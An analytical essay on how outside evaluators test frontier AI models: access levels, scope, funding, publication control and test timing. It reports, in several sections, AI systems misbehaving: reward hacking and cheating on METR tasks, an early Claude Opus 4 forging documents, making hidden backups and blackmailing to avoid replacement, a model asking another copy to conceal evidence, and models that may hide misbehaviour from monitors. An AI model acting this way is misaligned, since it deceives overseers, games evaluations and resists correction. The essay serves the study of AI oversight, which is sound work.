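Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment, and METR could tell readers so because its agreement with the company allowed it. Other evaluators have signed contracts that kept even their own terms confidential. These agreements follow no common standard, so each evaluator negotiates its own, and one that gets generous access may get little freedom to publish.

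### What evaluators can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into three parts: what they can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

With "black-box" access, evaluators send prompts to the model and read its responses. Customers use a model in the same way, but evaluators may also get checkpoints from training, the chain of thought, a helpful-only version, or a way to switch off the filters. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, including the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. "White-box" access lets them inspect and alter everything that happens inside the model. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining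 these types of access with different amounts of information.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | The model's standing instructions, a list of its safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | How much hazardous material was in the training data, how the developer ran its own tests | A large jump in capability |
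| AL3 | White-box | The developer's full test reports and transcripts of its attacks on the model | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

Grey-box access helps most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer to a question about nerve agents once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only read answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 tries. With grey-box access, the evaluator can see the probability of each word and multiply these together to calculate how likely that answer is, without waiting for the model to produce it.

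Evaluators can also miss a danger if they have too little time or computing power. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in one of UK AISI's hacking tests, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even that result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

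Limited access also produces false alarms. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. It fell to about 6 hours after reviewers of the runs found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the model could handle tasks about twice as long as it could.

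Deeper access sometimes makes a result harder to interpret. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would fail on purpose. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test. It may therefore have behaved well because it thought it was being tested.

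More of one kind of access doesn't make up for too little of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Evaluators who can only send prompts will find it very hard to detect one, even if the developer shows them all the training data. Deep access is also of little use without enough time. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with up to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or rerun those that failed. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

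Evaluators learn some of what they need to know from a company's employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo began a four-month pilot inside OpenAI in November 2026, but it can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx also objected that none of OpenAI's new assessors can read Slack, where employees talk to one another. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

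Evaluators may not realise what they haven't seen. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. Reuters reports that they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have had to rely on the incomplete set.

The evaluators also had more material than they could read. According to Mother Jones, the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one member, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, makes a similar point about METR's work at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that six people with an employee's access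 will get as many documents as an employee does and will have to leave some unread.

The embedded agreements of late 2026 change timing as well as access. Apollo's pilot covers both training checkpoints and finished models. If Apollo finds something that its three-day test of Astra missed, we won't know whether that's because it looked more deeply or earlier.

### Who decides what to test

Developers usually let outside evaluators choose their own methods, but often decide what those evaluators may test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's commissions to independent labs as open-ended testing in which the outside teams apply their own methods.

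An outside evaluator can have some freedom to choose its methods and still miss problems because its scope is restricted. In its first assessment under the November 2026 agreements, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments, but it may only look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine the quality of selected OpenAI alignment tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, points out that none of the agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments.

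OpenAI has a good argument for advising evaluators on technique. A model's performance on long tasks depends heavily on the software around it, which developers call a harness. GPT-5.5 did better in hacking exercises when its harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts, so an outsider who didn't know this would have underestimated the danger. OpenAI therefore gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks those who measure capability to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent.

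Evaluators should not refuse this help just to stay independent. But if they use only the developer's set-up, they risk missing the same problems it misses. They could avoid this by running their own set-up as well, though a team with four days may not have time for both.

When outsiders can't repeat a test, they can still review how the developer did it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it towards dangerous skills to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers could have run the same experiment, but OpenAI asked outsiders to comment on its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers can see what difference the outsiders made.

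### Who pays, and who picks the evaluator

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment. Transluce is taking none for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI is covering computing costs and providing devices and a workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

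Non-profits that refuse developers' money usually rely on donors, but some critics still doubt their independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who say METR isn't really independent of Anthropic, because the company has ties to the AI safety movement that METR came from, Clubic reports. People who share a developer's outlook may well share its mistakes or trust its staff too readily. But METR doesn't lose income when it contradicts Anthropic, as it did in its review of the February risk report.

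The dispute over Accenture is about its financial ties to Anthropic. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture bought in 2026, leads the firm's evaluation work for Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase of this work. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

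The evaluators' open letter rules out this kind of side business. By October it had more than 200 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Anthropic's stated requirements are similar. It wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

An evaluator's other business with the developer is probably a bigger problem than the evaluation fee. Suppose Anthropic pays an evaluator $10 million, fixed in advance, while a joint venture between them earns the evaluator $200 million a year. A critical report couldn't reduce the fee, but it could damage the joint venture, and the evaluator's managers would know this even if nobody threatened them.

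Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It can supply many more people than a non-profit can, which would help with Krell's worry about unread documents, and it probably gets only a small part of its income from Anthropic. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, told Reuters that "evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report". He is right, but readers can't tell how much the joint business influences Accenture. Publishing the value of both contracts would help, as would having someone else pay for the evaluations. Anthropic thinks that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually do so, much as a central fund paid the auditors under the new system in Gujarat.

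Developers also choose which evaluators get access. OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's embedded team and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but an evaluator can't easily tell whether a company rejected someone for being a security risk or for being difficult to work with.

In their talks with evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to one of Reuters' sources. This would make it harder for secrets to reach a rival but would leave evaluators more dependent on a single company. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have "very privileged access" and know that they give something up for it.

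Goodfire, the fourth of OpenAI's November assessors, has a different relationship with the company. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. thezvi thinks its agreement looks more like contract work than evaluation. That seems fair, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The arrangement does no harm as long as nobody treats the work as an outside evaluation of OpenAI's safety.

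### Who controls the report

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. They defined confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, whatever the tester discovered by using them, and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it cited reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular that were published after such a review. Under terms like these, however, a developer could refuse to approve a report, and the tester might not be free to explain why it was not published.

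In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, according to two people who spoke to Reuters about the private talks. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted.

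Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. Anthropic did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether OpenAI had made major redactions.

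On 15 October Anthropic announced an agreement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the agreement and a three-tier system for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they learn more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The highest tier adds employee-level access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far.

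OpenAI named its four embedded assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares two of OpenAI's agreements with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Main limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
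| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Lowest tier, so Anthropic decides what it sees | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Conversations mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
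| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their chains of thought and selected alignment tests | OpenAI decides on any request for more | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

METR has by far the strongest terms. Anthropic allows and encourages the staff METR meets to share information with it as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR also keeps the embedded team's work confidential from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects, which should reduce leaks and conflicts of interest.

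Transluce's limit on internal-only models is serious because OpenAI's staff use new models first, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside an internal evaluation. If Transluce finds its worst result in a model that OpenAI hasn't released, the public won't hear about it. But the complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions. This is close to the double reporting that Scriven recommended, although the committee belongs to the organisation that Transluce is evaluating.

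An unusual rule limits what Apollo can publish from its conversations with OpenAI employees. If an engineer says her colleagues skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from the test logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but the facts that only employees know become the hardest to publish, even though they are the main reason to interview employees.

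Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has negotiated a similar right and will list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. These rights are a clear improvement on a contract with secret terms, because readers can judge how much to discount a conclusion even though they still don't have the missing evidence.

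Even without a veto, a developer can influence a report. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face breach after feedback from OpenAI. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. No contract could remove that pressure, because it comes from the developer's freedom not to invite anyone next time.

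METR had tried another arrangement earlier in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence for one joint report. According to METR's explanation, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no editorial control. With four companies taking part, each would probably have found it awkward to be the only one to withdraw.

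### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on insiders who are willing to talk to them, so they took an interest when OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

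The three then criticised the November agreements. They argued that the conditions made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted, and that the company had retreated from a public promise. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made the commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

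OpenAI defends the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time.

The critics are right that the access terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The dismissals are harder to judge. Whether they were justified depends on what the three shared and what permission they had, and a company must be able to act against staff who leak secrets. Even if OpenAI was justified, its remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. Protection from retaliation is one of the conditions in the evaluators' letter, and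 an approved list of staff to interview is much less useful if the people on it are afraid to speak.

### The case for limits

Developers have real secrets, and an evaluator who spends months inside one company and then moves to another will remember which training methods worked, even if she has signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic gives this risk as its reason for not sharing model architecture with METR, though it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Some information is also dangerous in itself. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is useful evidence for an evaluator, but it is just as useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

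Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries have dealt with similar problems by having auditors and inspectors work in secure reading rooms, use temporary accounts, and leave a record of every file they open. An evaluator can study much of a model's inner workings through a controlled connection while the model stays on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues admit that some advanced privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large models, and that setting up safeguards takes time that staff may not have.

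These measures control what evaluators can take away, so they address the worry about theft much better than the worry about publication. The evidence that a model is dangerous may itself be a trade secret. If an evaluator concludes that a new training method makes a model more deceptive, it can hardly explain why without describing the method. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access. Under this proposal, some evidence in a case like this would stay secret, but readers would know it exists.

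Developers could let a second outside team read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. That would give readers a check on the reasoning without revealing the method to rivals.

### What governments require

All these agreements are voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how to carry it out. OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. That is probably true, but the accord is so general that an agreement with almost any outside evaluator would do so.

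Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, with at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The code doesn't define appropriate access in practical terms, but refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own interpretation, and a company that wants to give less access could read the code differently.

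Pressure may also come from the courts. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangers to the public early. Anthropic admits the comparison isn't perfect, and Krell notes that regulators send big banks whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. The examiners also work for a regulator, so the bank can't choose them, set their questions or ask them to leave.

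## What does testing during development show that testing after release does not?

Whether the evaluators are employees or outsiders, the timing of a test affects what they can observe, how well the result describes the model that people will use, and what the developer can still change. Bank examiners, for example, work at the bank all year, so they can raise a problem while the bank still has time to correct it. Outside evaluators of AI models have mostly started in the last weeks before release or afterwards, although some of the embedded agreements of late 2026 let them start during training.

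| | During training | Just before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can observe | How behaviour changes from one checkpoint to the next | The finished or nearly finished model, often with its planned safeguards | Real users, new tools and attacks, effects on society |
| Main source of error | Later training may change the model | Short testing windows | Many failures go unnoticed or unreported |
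| What the developer can still change | Almost everything, including the training itself | Mostly safeguards, access and the release date | Safeguards and access, but not harm already done or copies already downloaded |

Weidinger and colleagues write that capability tests can guide development and give an early indication of possible harm. But they think nobody can tell whether a capability is a risk without knowing who will use the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances. This suggests that early evaluation is less accurate than late evaluation but does more to shape the model.

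The trade-off is plausible, but later tests may not always give more accurate results. An early test may measure a checkpoint correctly and still be a poor guide to the released model, because the developer kept training it. Later tests are less exposed to this problem, but evaluators are more likely to have too little time to measure the model well.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it let Apollo Research test an early version for scheming, which means pursuing a goal by secretly working against the people in charge. Apollo put the model into simulated workplaces, gave it a goal and watched what it did when something got in the way, such as a plan to replace it with another model.

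In the most extreme run, the early version was working for a fictional agricultural company. It forged a ten-year commitment to an animal-welfare strategy. The document included signatures from regulators and shareholders and set $5 billion in penalties for breaking the commitment. The early version also made hidden backups and wrote a program meant to keep restoring its "ethical protocols" after it was gone. The program contained a mistake and probably would have failed, even in the simulation.

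Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, either to customers or internally. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the advice the day after the release, along with a test from Anthropic's system card in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

Apollo Research later ran the same tests on the released model. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares the two versions in two settings. In one, Apollo told the model to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. In the other, Apollo gave the model a goal without urging the model to pursue it, except in one task, which had no goal.

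Without the urging, the released model schemed about half as often as the early one, a statistically significant difference. It did better on five tasks and worse on one, though it still schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With the urging, it did better on four tasks and worse on three, and the overall rate didn't change significantly.

The evaluator and the tests were the same both times, so the difference probably comes from the model. The early result therefore overstated how often the released model would scheme without encouragement, but it predicted the model's behavior under strong instructions fairly well. Later training may have changed what the model was inclined to do on its own more than what it would do under such instructions. Apollo warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because its tests mix what a model can do with what it tends to do.

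Apollo's warning came early enough to be useful, but it is harder to say whether it shaped the released model. The early version had a bug, according to the news digest Best of AI, and Anthropic acknowledged evidence of deceptive behaviour in Opus 4. Fixing the bug may explain some of the improvement, and so may safety training that Anthropic would have done anyway.

Apollo's advice caused some confusion. Apollo gave it without knowing how Anthropic had trained the model, or which safeguards Anthropic had applied and planned to add. It had also not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it judged that the early version schemed far more than earlier models. Apollo remains unsure whether its recommendation was right or too cautious. It now thinks it should have recommended that Anthropic investigate the source of the scheming and do more safety training before deploying the model.

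Both versions of the advice rest on the same evidence, but the revised one is much more clearly meant to guide development. A recommendation not to deploy sounds like a verdict on a product, and some readers took it as one, although the version already on sale was not the one tested. Evaluators who publish an early finding should say which checkpoint they tested and what they think should happen next. The developer should then say what it changed and, ideally, let the same team repeat the test, as Anthropic did here.

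### Two weeks before release

Just before release, the developer has usually finished most of the training, so a test result is less likely to go out of date. The main problem is the limited time for testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an early pilot that divided testing into three tiers. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If they produced a worrying or surprising result, the institute spent another one to two weeks on manual work, such as trying new attacks and examining individual successes and failures. The deepest tier took several more weeks and could include uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

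By these figures, METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 would be enough for automated tests and perhaps some manual ones, but not for an uplift study. An evaluator who finds something strange on the tenth day also can't follow it up.

A tiered approach saves time because only worrying results from quick tests lead to more work, but it depends on those tests detecting the danger. If, for example, they flag eight of every ten models that need a closer look, the other two are released without one, and nobody knows which two. The AI Security Institute considers it an open question how far quick tests can replace slower ones.

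METR limited its Opus 5.5 evaluation to the acceleration of AI research. It did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, and did not assess the model's alignment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures had not shown AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. That conclusion may well be right, but a ten-day test can be consistent with it without giving it much support.

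Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. This limited METR's independence, and a longer testing window would not have changed that.

A developer can still act on what it learns at this stage, but usually by changing the safeguards around the model. For example, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used on other models. Because of the new model's hacking abilities, it also temporarily used a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms from its filters. Changing the model itself takes longer, so a serious finding in the last two weeks before release may force a developer to choose between delaying the release and relying on safeguards.

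Testing the final version doesn't guarantee an accurate result either. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and couldn't settle on a figure for its time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted these runs:

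| How METR treated runs with cheating | Time horizon at 50% reliability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though METR had the final checkpoint. In Apollo's test of Opus 4, the error from later training was about a factor of two. Accuracy therefore depends on more than how close the tested model is to the finished product. The two tests measured different things, so the comparison doesn't show that early testing is generally more accurate.

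METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It based its conclusion that the model couldn't fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR also thinks traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection when it misbehaves, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model behaved badly during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

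Testing during development can show how a model's behaviour changed before release. Suppose tests find that a model conceals evidence in 5% of runs in March and in none in June. An evaluator who tested only the June model would see no concealment. One who tested both checkpoints would see the change and could ask what the developer did in April and May. The developer might have removed the model's reasons to conceal things, which would be good news, or it might have penalised the model whenever a monitor caught it, in which case the model might just have become better at hiding.

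### What evaluators can learn after release

Users do things that no evaluator thought of, and there are far more users than evaluators. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of a million. Evaluators who run 10,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers have ten million conversations a day, the model will give such advice about ten times a day, though many of the people who receive it may never find out that it was wrong.

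Some effects are also difficult to reproduce in a test. Weidinger and colleagues give misinformation as an example. Before anybody uses a model, evaluators can measure how often it makes false statements. Whether people believe these statements depends partly on who they are and on how clearly the product labels the statements. Researchers could study this with volunteers before release. It would be hard to learn much in advance about the effect on public knowledge as a whole, because that depends on how many people use the model and on whether fact-checkers and other institutions correct its mistakes.

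A model may also become more capable after release without any update from its developer. The AI Security Institute notes that other people's research can bring out new capabilities, such as by producing better software for running the model as an agent or a new way around its safeguards. Even a pre-release test that uses the best available tools can't show what the model will do with tools developed later.

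Evaluators may also find faults later because they have more time. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected. Anthropic had released the model in February. We can't tell whether METR found the misbehaviour because its review came later, or whether a second evaluator would have found it before release.

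To separate the effect of timing from that of the developer's involvement, we would want the same evaluator to test the same model before and after release. METR seems well placed to do this, but its published evaluations don't allow a simple comparison. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. Developers took part in 12 of them, all about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three were about models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. If the two groups of reports reached different conclusions, the reason could be differences between the companies' models rather than the timing or the developer's involvement.

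GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, allows a better comparison. Before release, METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR's later estimate was 2 hours 53 minutes on its original set of tasks and 3 hours 57 minutes on a larger set. The pre-release estimate was therefore close to the later one on the original tasks, and most of the later increase seems to have come from changing the test. However, this is only one model, and the pre-release range was so wide that only a very different later estimate would have fallen outside it.

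Evaluators who wait for the release don't always get a clearer answer. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's evidence from tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. This fits METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with six months can write better tasks and check more runs by hand, but extra time with the old tests won't help much if models are becoming too capable for them or cheating on them.

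The extra time may not exist in practice either. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has limited capacity, so it may skip a model or publish a measurement some time after the model's release, when the company may already have replaced it.

### When the danger comes before release

Testing shortly before release can be early enough if a model's main danger is that a customer might use it to build a weapon, because the developer can still withhold the model. But some risks begin while only the developer has the model. METR pointed out in its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that these include automated AI research and rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also running inside OpenAI's own evaluation.

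AI companies now use agents for a large part of their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of tasks that involved launching them. An agent that behaves badly in a company's internal work could affect that company's next model without reaching a customer.

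Tests of released models can also give an outdated picture because developers use newer models internally. Rodriguez reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration drew on scores for three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had continued at its old pace apart from one jump, with Mythos.

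The lag between a company's internal and public models becomes more serious as progress speeds up. If the internal models are six months ahead and the pace of progress doubles, an evaluator who tests only public models is behind by as much progress as used to take a year. Infobae reports that METR found no evidence of major obstacles to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, although METR's view had changed several times during the assessment and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

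Evaluators can partly make up for this by forecasting the risk from future models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assessed whether the model itself was dangerous, then extrapolated from the trend in capabilities to put an upper limit on the risk from models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months. An assessment like this can cover a model before anyone starts using it internally. However, it assumes that the trend won't suddenly break, and a break may show up first in a company's unreleased models.

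Testing the internal models directly would be more reliable. The AI Security Institute has suggested testing a model whenever its scores on general benchmarks exceed the previous best, even during training. A developer could make internal use depend on such a test, as OpenAI now does with its blocking alignment evaluation. Outsiders could take part too, but a company that wants its engineers to start using a new model within days probably won't wait 20 business days for them. A reasonable compromise would be a short test before limited internal use and a longer one before the model gets access to more systems.

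### Does early feedback make a model safer?

None of these cases compares formative with summative safety evaluation of the same AI model, and such a study may not exist. Apollo's two tests of Opus 4 come closest, but they compare two versions of the model. They show how much it changed between versions, not how much of that change was due to feedback. METR's figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggest that a measurement made before release can still be accurate later, but they don't show whether the measurement improved anything.

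A developer could test whether formative evaluation makes a model safer by making two copies of one checkpoint and training both for another three months with the same computing power and general safety training. An evaluation team would test both copies every two weeks. The developers of one copy would see the results and could respond to them, while the developers of the other would see no results until the end. A separate team, which didn't know which copy was which, would then test both with problems that neither group of developers had seen. If the copy with feedback did better on these problems, the formative evaluation would have made it safer.

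The results of training vary partly by chance, so the developer would need to repeat the experiment with several pairs of copies. That would be extremely expensive with a model the size of GPT-6 Astra, and few companies would withhold safety findings from the people training a model they meant to sell. The experiment would be affordable and less risky with small research models, but the results might not apply to larger ones, especially if larger models are better at recognising tests.

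## Can a test still be trusted after developers have used it to improve the model?

The experiment just described would end by testing both copies on problems that neither group of developers had seen. If it used the original test, the copy with feedback would probably score higher even if it were no safer, because its developers would have spent three months correcting what that test measures. Each result developers see can help them improve the model, but it also makes the same test weaker evidence about the next version.

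### From a failure to a fix

Suppose a tester finds that a model will explain how to secretly track someone's phone if the user says it is for a novel. The developers repeat the prompt to confirm the failure, then vary it to find the cause, which might be the fictional framing, the topic or a particular phrase. They write more examples with the responses they want and train the model on them, or they add a filter or change the model's standing instructions. Then they run the test again and check that the model still helps novelists with harmless requests.

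The model may have learned that a fictional framing doesn't make a harmful request acceptable, or it may have learned to refuse requests that mention novels and phones. It would pass the original test either way, but only the first fixes the underlying problem rather than just the tested cases.

New prompts can show the difference, but they may also be harder or easier than the old ones. The developers can check this by running the new prompts on the checkpoint they saved before the fix. Suppose each set has 1,000 prompts:

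| | Failures on the original prompts | Failures on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 100 | 140 |
| After the fix | 5 | 70 |

The new prompts are harder, since the old checkpoint fails more of them. The fix seems to have removed 95% of failures on the original prompts, but it removed half of the failures on the new ones.

Coding tests show a similar pattern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models on 89 familiar programming tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the familiar tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have become too specialised in the familiar tasks. But this comparison has no equivalent of the "before" row, so some of the drop could be because the changed tasks are harder.

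### How fast a test can wear out

Developers can overfit to a test without seeing its questions, by keeping changes that raise the score and dropping those that lower it. Some of the changes they keep will have raised the score by luck. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies how much this can mislead people who reuse the same data.

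Suppose a test has *n* items, drawn at random from the situations we care about, and developers use it to score *k* versions of a model. The largest gap between a version's score and its true success rate grows roughly like this:

- √(ln *k* / *n*) if the developers fix all the versions in advance
- √(*k* / *n*) in the worst case, if each version may depend on earlier scores

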